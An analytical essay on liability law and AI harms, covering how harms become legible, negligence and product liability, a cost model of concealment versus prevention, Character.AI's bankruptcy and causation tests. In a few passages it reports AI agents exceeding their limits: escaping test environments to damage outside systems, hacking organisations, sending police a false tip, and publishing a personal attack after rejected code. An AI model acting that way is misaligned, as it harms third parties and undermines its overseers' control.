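# How Liability Rules Decide Which AI Harms Become Legible

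## What it takes for a harm to reach a court

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm done to someone else. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures a person, liability rules decide whether the victim bears the loss or can pass it to the developer (the firm that built the system) or the deployer (the firm or person that put it to use). The rules are also meant to give firms a reason to prevent accidents, since they expect to pay for them, but this incentive weakens when victims are less likely to prove their case.

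Call a harm *legible* when a court or regulator can act on it. Getting there takes four steps. Someone has to notice the harm, record it, trace it to a cause, and tie that cause to a responsible party. The last two steps together make up *attribution*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems cause 1,000 harms in a year:

| Step | Share that gets through | Harms left | How an AI harm might drop out |
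|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices it | 50% | 500 | A job applicant never learns that a faulty screening model rejected her |
| Someone records it | 40% | 200 | A user closes the chat and nobody keeps a copy |
| Someone traces it to a cause | 30% | 60 | The medical advice was bad, but the patient was already ill |
| Someone ties it to a responsible party and makes a claim | 50% | 30 | The victim cannot find out whose model the app ran on |

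Thirty harms out of 1,000 end in a claim, though no single step removes more than 70% of the harms that reach it. Because the rates multiply, fixing one step still leaves most harms without a claim. If investigators traced every recorded harm to its cause and nothing else changed, only 100 of the 1,000 harms would end in a claim.

An earlier version of this idea comes from the sociology of law. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the path to a dispute into naming, blaming and claiming: a person perceives an injury, holds someone else at fault for it, and asks that party for a remedy. In one of its examples, asbestosis became a basis for compensation only after shipyard workers who installed insulation stopped taking it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Most harms drop out at these early stages, before anyone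 calls a lawyer, and Felstiner and colleagues noted that whoever caused an injury may manipulate the information victims need to perceive it. Naming and blaming can happen entirely in the victim's head, but a court needs evidence, so recording and tracing count as separate steps.

Figures for injuries of all kinds show attrition on a similar scale. Ellen Bublick's 2025 review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, discusses a RAND survey of more than 17,000 American adults, roughly 3,000 of whom had suffered a significant injury or illness in 2017. About 26% of this group thought someone else was to blame, 7% sought compensation and 2% sued. Many illnesses are nobody's fault, so the 2% does not measure how many wrongs went unanswered. Among people who did blame someone, 93% of those with an extremely serious injury sought compensation, and claims were more likely where suing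 is already routine, such as after car crashes and medical treatment. Lawyers turned away 53% of prospective plaintiffs, usually because a suit would cost too much for too small a chance of recovery. A mild, novel AI harm would therefore be less likely to lead to a claim, and if it were also expensive to prove, lawyers would be more likely to turn the case away.

### Real, public and compensated harms

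A harm can be real without being legible. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim can see that her money is gone, but she may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which system.

Publicity does not make a harm legible either. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy who had died earlier that year, sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. They allege that the chatbot designed the schedule on which she came off her anti-seizure medicine, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Her daily dose went from 400 milligrams to zero, according to the complaint. When EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) appeared, no court had tested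 the allegation that this contributed to her death. Despite the press coverage, the parents will need evidence that stopping the drug killed her and that she would not have stopped without the chatbot. In another suit, covered in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026), a mother similarly alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death.

Defendants can also pay to settle a lawsuit before its facts are proved. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed early in 2026 to settle *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and four related cases. Megan Garcia had blamed a Character.AI chatbot for her teenage son's suicide. The judge had refused to dismiss the case in 2025, but that meant only that her allegations, if true, could support a claim. The case settled before a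 jury had decided whether they were true.

### What a claim has to show

Suits like these are mostly tort suits. A tort is an act or omission that causes harm for which the law gives a remedy. In the United States, tort law is largely state law that judges have built up case by case. The most general tort is *negligence*, or liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) breaks a negligence claim into duty, breach, injury and causation, all of which the plaintiff (the person suing) must normally prove.

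A hypothetical from van der Merwe and colleagues shows what each of them involves. A company's researchers are testing a new model and prompt it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes the test environment and damages property on millions of machines. The owner of one machine must show that the company owed her a duty of care, which is seldom in doubt when the company could foresee the property damage. She must show breach, meaning that the company's containment measures fell short of what a reasonable developer would have used. Her injury, which lawyers also call damage, is the ruined machine. For causation, she must show that the machine would have been fine but for the company's carelessness, and that the damage is not too remote from that carelessness for a court to hold the company liable.

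A claim can fail because the defendant owed no duty of care, even when every fact is documented. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer after its developer's negligence causes it to malfunction. Under current negligence law, the customer would recover nothing from the developer, because a duty to guard against purely financial loss exists only in narrow circumstances.

Under *strict liability*, a defendant must pay for the damage he causes even if he was careful, though the victim must still prove the damage and its cause. The rule applies to someone who stores explosives in a populated area, for example, and some scholars want to extend it to advanced AI.

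*Product liability* is the liability of makers and sellers for harm caused by a defective product. It protects bystanders as well as buyers (Congressional Research Service, *Products Liability*, 2014). The plaintiff has to show that a commercial seller sold the product in a defective condition and that the defect caused the injury. American law recognises three kinds of defect: design, manufacture and warning (Gabison and Xian, *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, 2025). For design defects, courts may ask whether a better design was available, which makes the maker's care relevant again. In practice, product liability is therefore strict in some respects and close to negligence in others, and the mixture differs from state to state.

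Strict product liability was invented partly because injured people had trouble getting evidence. In a 1944 California case about a Coca-Cola bottle, which Ramakrishnan cites, Justice Roger Traynor observed that an injured customer cannot identify the cause of a defect, because only the manufacturer knows the manufacturing process. That reasoning applies rather well to AI, but it is less clear how far the doctrine does. The federal court in *Garcia* let product claims go ahead, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service, and ordinary negligence remains the only tort liability that plainly applies to AI developers.

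Under all of these rules, the plaintiff normally carries the burden of proof and must show that each element of her claim is "more likely than not" true. She gets nothing if the jury puts the chance of any element at 49% rather than 51%. This standard is much easier to meet than the criminal standard of "beyond reasonable doubt", but overwhelming proof that a developer was careless cannot make up for thin proof that the carelessness hurt her.

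### Discovery, privilege and settlement

Much of the evidence a plaintiff needs is in the defendant's files. *Discovery* is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and data. In American courts it is broad and covers emails, test results and design memos. Judges often delay discovery until they have decided that the complaint describes a plausible claim, so a victim needs some evidence before they can get the rest.

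*Attorney-client privilege* is the right to keep confidential legal advice out of evidence. It protects what client and lawyer tell each other but not the underlying facts, so a firm cannot hide a test result simply by copying a lawyer on the email. It is much harder for an opponent to obtain material from an inquiry that lawyers run in order to advise the firm.

*Settlement* ends a case by agreement, usually for money, with no finding about fault and often with a promise to keep the terms secret. The vast majority of viable tort claims end this way, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. A claim that goes to judgment can take years or even decades, so settling gets the victim paid sooner. But unless documents have already come out in open court, the next victim has nothing from the earlier case to build on.

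Ramakrishnan expects that when a chatbot has actively encouraged a child to commit suicide, discovery would usually turn up enough evidence of negligence to reach a jury. But he worries about the cost of finding that evidence, which lowers the settlement a plaintiff can hope for and may keep some people from suing.

### Why AI harms are hard to follow

Unlike a broken ladder, which can be kept as evidence until the trial, a chatbot's answer can't be reliably reproduced. Gabison and Xian list instability among the typical flaws of agents built on language models, meaning that the same prompt produces different behaviour on different runs. An investigator who types in the victim's question and gets a sensible reply has therefore learned very little, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

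A plaintiff would benefit from having the original exchange, the exact version and settings of the model that produced it, and the results of the developer's own tests. A user may have saved the conversation, but the developer or deployer holds the rest. A bystander injured by the system will probably have none of it.

Several firms may also be involved in a single harm. One company may supply the model, a second may build an agent on it, and a third may offer that agent to customers through its software platform. Each then has some grounds for blaming the others. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, thinks the main obstacle to allocating liability is that causation is spread across many people, and that talk of "autonomous" machines distracts from this problem.

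A harm may also stay out of court because each person's loss is too small to sue over, even when the total is large. A pricing error that costs a million customers $20 each, for example, adds up to $20 million. Class actions, in which a single suit covers a whole group, exist for such cases, but the members' claims must have enough in common, and that is harder to show when outputs differ from user to user. Some harms, such as election interference, can hardly be divided into individual injuries at all.

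Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks that scholars exaggerate the novelty of these problems. Courts already handle uncertain causes in medical malpractice, where a patient might have got worse even with the best treatment, and Herbosch would extend the same solutions to AI with some targeted changes. The comparison seems fair for causation, but it is weaker for the earlier steps. Hospital staff routinely keep a chart that the patient can ask to see, while AI systems have no equally uniform record.

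The cases that reach court are roughly the ones we would expect given these obstacles. Many of the early suits against chatbot developers concern deaths, and conversations with a chatbot leave a written record. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that brings such suits, announced three more against OpenAI in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Ramakrishnan observes that the new bills and statutes on AI liability also mostly address harms like chatbot-related suicides. The court record can't show whether these are the most common or most damaging harms that AI systems cause.

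Developers also know about this filtering, and it gives them a choice. In the example of 1,000 harms and 30 claims, a developer could cut the claims to 15 either by halving the number of harms or by halving the share that anyone records. The first approach is prevention. The second is a form of *concealment*, which covers anything a firm does that lowers the chance of attribution without lowering the harm. Concealment need not involve lying or destroying documents, since failing to investigate is often enough. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that negligence liability may lead companies to minimise their legal exposure instead of the risk. Which approach a firm chooses depends a good deal on what each costs, and legal rules set much of that cost. The question for each rule is therefore when it makes prevention cheaper and when it makes concealment cheaper.

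## Prevention and concealment as two ways to lower a legal bill

A small cost model captures the choice between prevention and concealment. Suppose a firm spends x dollars a year on care and c dollars on concealment. Its products cause h(x) harms a year, and more care means fewer harms. Each harm ends in payment with probability q(c), and more concealment means a lower probability. With damages of D per harm, the firm's expected yearly cost is

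x + c + h(x) · q(c) · D

The last term is the expected legal bill. Care lowers it through h, and concealment lowers it through q.

The firm has found its cheapest mix when moving a dollar into or out of either budget would save nothing. Setting the derivatives with respect to x and c to zero gives two conditions:

Care: −h′(x) · q(c) · D = 1

Concealment: −h(x) · q′(c) · D = 1

The firm spends on care, which prevents harm, and on concealment, which lowers the chance of having to pay for harm, until the last dollar spent on each reduces expected payments by one dollar. If even the first dollar spent on one of them saves less than a dollar, the firm spends nothing on it.

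Spending on either prevention or concealment also reduces the legal savings from the other. A firm that has cut its chance of paying from 80% to 20% saves only a quarter as much by preventing a harm, because the care condition contains q. Similarly, the concealment condition contains h, so a firm with few harms has little to gain from hiding them. A start-up that never kept incident records may therefore find extra safety work hard to justify on legal grounds alone.

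### A worked example

In this invented example, a firm causes ten harms a year, D is $1 million and q is 0.8. The firm can halve the harms by spending $3 million on care, cut q to 0.2 by spending $1 million on concealment, or do both. If D equals what each victim loses, the last column gives the total cost to everyone, which is the firm's spending on care and concealment plus all the harm, whoever bears it.

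| Strategy | Spending ($m) | Harms | Expected payments ($m) | Firm's total ($m) | Cost to everyone ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Care | 3 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Concealment | 1 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Both | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 9 |

The firm conceals because this is its cheapest option, even though it has the highest total cost for everyone combined. Taking care without concealing would be best overall but would cost the firm $4 million more.

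These harms are already fairly legible. In the earlier example of 1,000 harms, only 3% ended in a claim. If q started at 3% here, the firm would expect to pay $300,000 a year and would have no reason to spend millions on care or concealment. So concealment matters most for harms that would otherwise reach a court. If nobody can trace a harm, liability gives the firm no reason to prevent it or hide it.

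### What larger damages do

Courts could respond by multiplying damages by some factor m. The firm's yearly total, in millions of dollars, would then be 8m with neither measure, 3 + 4m with care, 1 + 2m with concealment and 4 + m with both. Concealment alone is always cheaper than care alone, because it costs less and leaves a smaller legal bill. Once damages are more than tripled, using both is cheapest. At quadruple damages, for example, doing both costs $8 million, concealment alone $9 million and care alone $19 million. Large enough damages therefore halve the harms, but they never make care alone the cheapest choice, and the firm still pays for only one in five of the harms that remain.

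With other numbers, larger damages lead to more harm. Suppose concealment cost $6 million instead of $1 million. At the original damages, care alone would be cheapest, at $7 million against $8 million for concealment. Doubling the damages would raise the total to $11 million with care but only $10 million with concealment. The firm would drop its precautions, and harms would rise from five a year back to ten.

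Economists usually defend *punitive damages*, damages beyond what compensates the victim, as a correction for wrongdoers who escape liability. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that total damages should equal the harm divided by q, the chance that the injurer has to pay. For a $1 million harm, total damages are $1.25 million when q is 0.8. If a firm can lower q to 0.2, they rise to $5 million, and with damages of five times the harm, the firm in the example both takes care and conceals.

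A multiplier that applies only to concealed harms works better. With fivefold damages for those harms, the total would be $11 million for concealment alone, $9 million for concealment and care together, and $7 million for care alone, making care alone the cheapest option. However, a court would have to recognise the concealment in the few cases that still came before it.

American law leaves limited room for raising damages to make up for harms that never lead to payment. Punitive damages generally require malice, recklessness or something similar. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages will rarely be constitutional. If only 3% of harms led to payment, the economists' formula would set total damages at about 33 times the harm.

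### Removing the reward for concealment

Suppose instead that courts treat a missing record as proof of what the victim says it would have shown. Concealment then leaves q at 0.8. The firm's total is $8 million with neither care nor concealment, $7 million with care alone, $9 million with concealment alone and $8 million with both. It therefore chooses care alone, even though damages per harm have not changed. Courts can already impose some penalties for missing records, but a rule like this helps only a victim who has noticed the harm and can show that a record should exist.

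Strict liability would also change what is worth hiding. Kahn (2026) reports in *Strict liability is gaining traction* that support for applying it to AI companies was growing in October 2026, but warns that it might not work and could curtail open-source AI. Since a strictly liable firm pays even if it was careful, it gains much less by hiding evidence of carelessness, but it still gains by hiding that its system was involved. If strict liability raised q to 1 in the worked example but concealment could still cut it to 0.2, the firm would still pay $3 million to conceal.

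### Where the theory comes from

The economics of hiding from the law grew out of work on crime. Gary Becker is usually credited with the argument that the state could set fines very high and save money on policing. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, proved that the highest possible fine is not generally best when offenders can spend money on avoiding detection, because higher fines lead them to waste more money on it. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, argued that punishing the cover-up has the same problem, because people can hide that too.

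*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) compares how strict liability and negligence affect firms' incentive to investigate their risks. A strictly liable firm investigates whenever the knowledge is worth the cost, because it pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the risk. Under negligence, the result depends on what courts count as reasonable care. If courts judge a firm only by what it knew, it has too little reason to find out. The proof assumes that injurers pay for all the harm they cause, which is not true when they successfully conceal some of it.

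In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, Arlen (1994) applied similar reasoning to companies that are liable for their employees' crimes. A company that monitors its staff deters some crimes but also produces evidence of the rest. Suppose monitoring cuts the number of harms from ten to five but raises the chance that the company pays for each one from 30% to 80%. At $1 million per harm, expected payments rise from $3 million to $4 million, not counting the cost of monitoring. Tripling damages widens the gap from $1 million to $3 million. Arlen showed that when this effect is strong enough, higher penalties can reduce monitoring and increase crime. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) favoured combining high penalties with large reductions for firms that police themselves and report what they find.

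A duty to disclose can also discourage research. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled firms that can investigate their products before selling them. Mandatory disclosure gives consumers more of what firms already know, but firms investigate more under voluntary disclosure because they can withhold bad results. Either rule can be better when firms face no liability or only negligence liability. Under strict liability, the two rules are equivalent in the model because firms pay for the harm whether or not they disclose the risk.

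These results are all theoretical, and most concern crimes and consumer products. They show that an incentive to conceal can exist, but not how large it is for AI developers.

### Three forms of concealment

The model assigns concealment a single cost, but in practice the cost depends on the method. A firm can *suppress what it knows*, for instance by deleting a damaging test result or withholding it in discovery. This is the most expensive method, because it risks legal penalties and works only if everyone who saw the result stays silent.

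*Not finding out* is usually cheaper. A firm can skip a test, ignore a pattern in its complaints or never set up logging. It may even save money overall, since it doesn't pay for the test. This form of concealment also exposes a weakness in the model, which treats care and concealment as separate purchases. A firm that doesn't know how its product hurts people will struggle to prevent the harm at a reasonable price, so ignorance raises the cost of care as well as lowering q.

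A firm can also structure its business to spread responsibility over suppliers, subsidiaries and customers, partly through contract terms. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024) observe in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* that many providers of AI legal help include broad liability waivers in their terms and call the product "legal information" or "self-help", even though it effectively gives advice.

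Some evidence from other industries suggests that liability changes how firms organise themselves. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, estimated that attempts to avoid liability for slow-acting hazards increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because the number of small firms also grows for other reasons.

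Spreading a business over several firms does not always protect them from being sued. Character.AI's founders returned to Google in 2024 under a deal worth about $2.7 billion, and plaintiffs then named Google as a defendant (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*). The judge in *Garcia* let most of the claims proceed against both Character.AI and Google (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025). Nothing in these reports suggests that the companies designed the deal to avoid liability. Firms often have good reasons for arrangements that also make harm harder to attribute, such as deleting chats to protect privacy or hiring a contractor for specialised work.

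### Why a firm might keep good records anyway

The worked example leaves out several costs of concealment. Customers can leave after bad publicity even if nobody proves anything in court. If each harm also cost the firm more than $400,000 in lost business, whether or not it concealed, combining care with concealment would become cheaper than concealment alone. Care alone would still cost $2 million more than the combination. If concealment also kept the harms out of the news, the firm would have another reason to conceal, which is to protect its reputation.

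Leaks are a more direct threat to concealment. For care alone to be the firm's cheapest option in the example, concealment would have to carry an expected penalty of more than $4 million a year. With a 10% yearly chance of exposure, the penalty would have to exceed $40 million. Employees who object can also refuse to take part, resign or talk to a journalist, and losing good engineers over a cover-up hurts the firm too. But these pressures mostly discourage firms from suppressing results they already have. If a firm never ran a test, there are no results to leak, though someone could still leak the email in which an engineer asked for it.

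Records also help the people who build the system. Kahn reports that an internal Anthropic agent tried to fill in US visa application forms and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic apparently discovered this in its logs months later. Without the logs, it would have had trouble learning about the behaviour, let alone correcting it. The White House responded to the discovery by ordering Anthropic and other frontier developers to disclose any known incidents of this kind immediately. Logs can therefore help a developer reduce h but also raise q.

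A firm may also want the records for its own defence. A saved conversation might show that a chatbot repeatedly told the user to see a doctor, or that the user worked hard to get around its safeguards. If most records are like that, deleting them raises the firm's legal bill. But the firm has to decide what to keep before it knows which conversations will lead to a lawsuit.

With all this added, concealment looks less attractive than it does from the $3 million in the table alone, at least for a large developer with a well-known brand and engineers who use the logs every day. I expect it to be more attractive to a small company that has bought its model from someone else and has little use for the data.

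### Firms that cannot pay

The model also assumes that the firm can pay whatever it owes. Amir and colleagues apply to AI legal services Shavell's point that a "judgment-proof" firm ignores any liability beyond its assets. Suppose a company worth $50 million runs a 1% yearly risk of causing a $1 billion accident. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the company expects to lose only $500,000. It would not spend $2 million to remove the risk, although doing so would save society five times as much. Tripling the damages would not change its decision. It also has little reason to conceal harm, because it has so little at stake.

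Amir and colleagues consider the problem acute for early-stage companies, which can offer an automated service to thousands of users at little cost and so repeat a single error for all of them. The largest developers have far more money, but the damages from a large enough catastrophe could exceed their assets too. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, therefore proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, so that developers pay for the larger risk while they still can. The model implies a difficulty with this proposal, because the more a near miss costs a developer, the more the developer gains by concealing it.

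Liability insurance can pay victims when the firm could not, but the firm then responds to its premium instead of the damages. If the premium is the same whatever the firm does, neither care nor concealment saves it much. If the insurer looks only at past claims, concealing a harm lowers the premium just as preventing it does. To reward care without also rewarding concealment, an insurer has to examine the AI system itself.

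Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, recommend that, with test results feeding into the price. By their account, the market is far from doing this. Most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is "silent coverage" under existing policies that were not priced for AI, and some insurers are starting to exclude AI risks rather than price them. Nearly half of surveyed underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five surveyed businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Past claims are a poor guide when the technology changes within months. And because three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, one defect could produce claims from many policyholders at once. For the most extreme risks, Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer for frontier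 developers and government backstops. Several of them work in the insurance industry, which would gain from a larger market.

Insurers could also make harms more legible. Trout and colleagues want them to share incident data and to consider requiring a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. But an insurer loses money when its policyholder loses in court, so it would probably rather put those findings in an industry database than give them to a plaintiff.

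### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. The company reported assets of $50 million to $100 million, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), and debts of more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

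Lawsuits were only part of Character.AI's financial trouble. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed its high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Bot Mutiny also reports figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's declaration. The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month, while its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so it would have been losing money even without the lawsuits.

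The suits seem to have led to some prevention. Egypt Independent reports that after families sued, Character.AI added pop-ups pointing to mental health resources and barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its bots. US senators were also investigating the company's safety practices, so the suits may not be the only cause of these changes.

According to the court notice, the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. The buyer would get the business without the old lawsuits, and injured people would have to seek compensation from the sale proceeds and whatever else the company has left, including any liability insurance. Injury claims normally rank behind lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy. The filing also automatically pauses suits against the company, such as one the law firm Gibbs Mura announced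 two months earlier in *Character.AI Charged With Teen Mental Health Harm in Lawsuit* (2026).

On December 2 the company announced the winning bids (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid over $32 million for the platform, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for some of its legal claims. Together the bids come to little more than the minimum debt that Law360 reported. The court still has to approve both sales, and a hearing is scheduled for December 7 and 8.

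The five families who settled with Character.AI and Google may be better placed than later claimants. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether Character.AI still owed any of the money when it filed for bankruptcy. Google can pay its share. Bankruptcy doesn't normally pause suits against a solvent co-defendant, so other families can still sue Google, but they will have to show that Google itself was responsible.

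People who have not yet connected an injury with the chatbot are in the weakest position. *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company maintains its 163 million users are not creditors and proposed to tell them about the case through blog posts and links in the app instead of by mail. A parent who has deleted the app may never see the notice. The accounts and data of users under 18 will not go to the new owner. That protects children's privacy, but their conversations may also be the best evidence of what happened to them, and someone will have to preserve those conversations after the sale.

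## Proving that an AI system caused the harm

A family that sues a solvent company in time still has to prove causation. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a post from a University of Minnesota law journal, predicts that causation will decide the negligence and wrongful death claims in such suits. The law divides causation into several questions, and a claim can fail on any of them.

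### The tests of causation

*But-for causation* asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct or product. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025) describes the case of Adam Raine, who killed himself at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. His family is suing OpenAI. For a claim about careless design, the relevant comparison is with a ChatGPT that had the safeguards a reasonable developer would have added, rather than with a world without ChatGPT. Perhaps that version would have ended the conversations or alerted his parents. The family must show that this would probably have kept him alive, although no experiment can test it.

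The but-for test is often easier to pass when an AI agent damages a computer system. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside organisations in 2026, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* Suppose an agent breaks out of a test environment and wipes the order records on a supplier's server. Without the agent the records would still exist, so the supplier passes the but-for test if it can show that this agent was the intruder.

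Under the but-for test, neither of two events counts as a cause if each would have been enough to produce the harm alone. If a criminal wiped the same records at the same moment as the agent, removing either one alone would not have saved them, so each could blame the other. Courts avoid this by asking whether each was a *substantial factor* in the loss. California, where the Raine family sued, uses the phrase in ordinary cases too. Its standard jury instructions define a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that was more than remote or trivial. They also narrow the test by letting the judge tell jurors that conduct doesn't count if the same harm would have occurred without it.

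*General causation* is whether a thing can cause a kind of harm at all, and *specific causation* is whether it caused this person's harm. The supplier doesn't have to argue general causation, since everyone accepts that an intruder can delete files, and the server's access records may settle specific causation. In Raine, experts could disagree about both whether conversations with a chatbot can cause a suicide and whether these conversations did. In the October 2026 epilepsy suit, general causation is easier to prove because doctors know that stopping anti-seizure medicine can kill, but the parents will have difficulty proving specific causation.

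*Proximate cause* limits liability to harms closely enough connected to the risk the defendant created, usually foreseeable ones. It matters most when an *intervening act* by someone else comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm. Courts traditionally treated suicide as an act that ended the defendant's responsibility, unless the defendant had custody of the person or had caused the mental illness behind the suicide. However, an intervening act does not normally excuse a defendant who should have guarded against that act, and a suit over a chatbot's suicide safeguards depends heavily on this exception. In the supplier's case, a user may have given the agent a reckless instruction, and the supplier may have left its server unpatched. If the developer could have foreseen both, the user's and supplier's conduct would probably reduce what the developer pays without ending the claim.

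Foreseeability is harder to judge when an agent chooses its own steps. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a software maintainer's February 2026 report that a coding agent had published a personal attack on the maintainer after its code was rejected. The agent's operator had given it broad autonomy and reportedly did not review the post. Nobody foresaw that particular post, but some scholars would ask only whether developers can foresee that agents will misbehave in this general way. Yao accepts that this test helps to establish a duty of care, but objects that it doesn't show how a court should divide fault between operator and developer. California's AB 316 bars defendants from using a system's autonomy as a defence in itself, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

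### When the evidence is a statistic

For some harms there is no conversation or access record to examine, only a higher rate of harm among people who used a product. Courts worked out how to treat such evidence mostly in suits over drugs and chemicals. Let I₁ be the rate of a harm among people exposed to the product and I₀ the rate among people who were not. The relative risk, RR, is I₁/I₀. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the product accounts for the difference, I₁ − I₀. As a share of all the cases among exposed people, that is

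(I₁ − I₀)/I₁ = 1 − I₀/I₁ = 1 − 1/RR = (RR − 1)/RR

This *probability of causation* is the chance that a case picked at random from the exposed group is one of the extra ones. It exceeds 50% only when RR is above 2, so some courts take "more likely than not" to require a doubled risk.

Suppose that a harm affects 100 in every million people who don't use a product, that a million people do use it, and that every user who suffers the harm sues with only the statistic as evidence.

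| Relative risk | Cases among users | Extra cases | Probability of causation | Successful claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 150 | 50 | 33% | 0 |
| 1.9 | 190 | 90 | 47% | 0 |
| 2.5 | 250 | 150 | 60% | 250 |

At a relative risk of 1.5, every claim fails, even though the product caused a third of the cases. At 2.5, all 250 claims can succeed, including 100 from people who would have suffered the harm anyway. A developer that lowers the relative risk from 2.5 to 1.9 prevents 60 harms and avoids 250 payments, so it has a very strong reason to get under the threshold. Below the threshold, preventing the remaining 90 harms would not reduce its payments further.

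A developer can also get under the threshold by making it hard to study high-risk users separately. Suppose a third of users are heavy users with a relative risk of 2.5, and the product does not raise the risk for the rest. A study of heavy users alone would support about 83 successful claims, but a study of all users would find a relative risk of 1.5, and every claim would fail. The developer holds the usage data needed to separate the groups, and under this rule it would lose money by sharing that data.

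The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have long objected that the formula does not give the probability of causation. It is based on net extra cases, so it leaves out people who would have been harmed anyway but were harmed sooner because of the product. It can also be wrong when a product protects some users. If 100 of a chatbot's users would have died by suicide without it, and it prevents 30 of those deaths but causes 80 others, 150 users die. The relative risk is 1.5, so the formula gives 33%, but the chatbot caused 80 of the 150 deaths, or 53%.

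Another objection is that a relative risk describes an average user. A plaintiff's case may be stronger than average if they have no other risk factors, and weaker if they have several. Courts have differed over how much this matters. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court wanted studies showing a more than doubled risk when plaintiffs had no evidence that set them apart from other cases. In *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), New Jersey's highest court treated a relative risk of 2 as one piece of evidence among others. The New Jersey approach seems more sensible, since 2 has no special meaning once there is evidence about the individual.

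Relative risks are also hard to estimate for chatbots. People who are already in distress may use them more, which would raise the measured risk even if the conversations were harmless. Developers update their models frequently, so a three-year study would mix several products. Families suing over deaths they blame on chatbots therefore rely on the conversations as evidence.

### OpenAI's answer in Raine

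OpenAI responded to the Raine suit on November 25, 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that a full reading of Adam's chats shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. He had told the chatbot that he had significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. The company also said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

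Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts matter to but-for causation because the more likely he was to die anyway, the harder it is to show that he would have lived without the chatbot. But under the "eggshell skull" rule, a defendant must take a victim as it finds him, so if Adam would have lived without the conversations, his vulnerability does not excuse OpenAI. A risk is also easier to foresee when the user has described it to the chatbot.

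The 100 referrals could help either side. They suggest that he had ignored the safeguard many times, so one more message would probably not have saved him. They also suggest that the system repeatedly detected the danger but continued the conversation, which supports a claim that it should have done something other than refer him again. A jury's view probably depends on which alternative design the family proposes.

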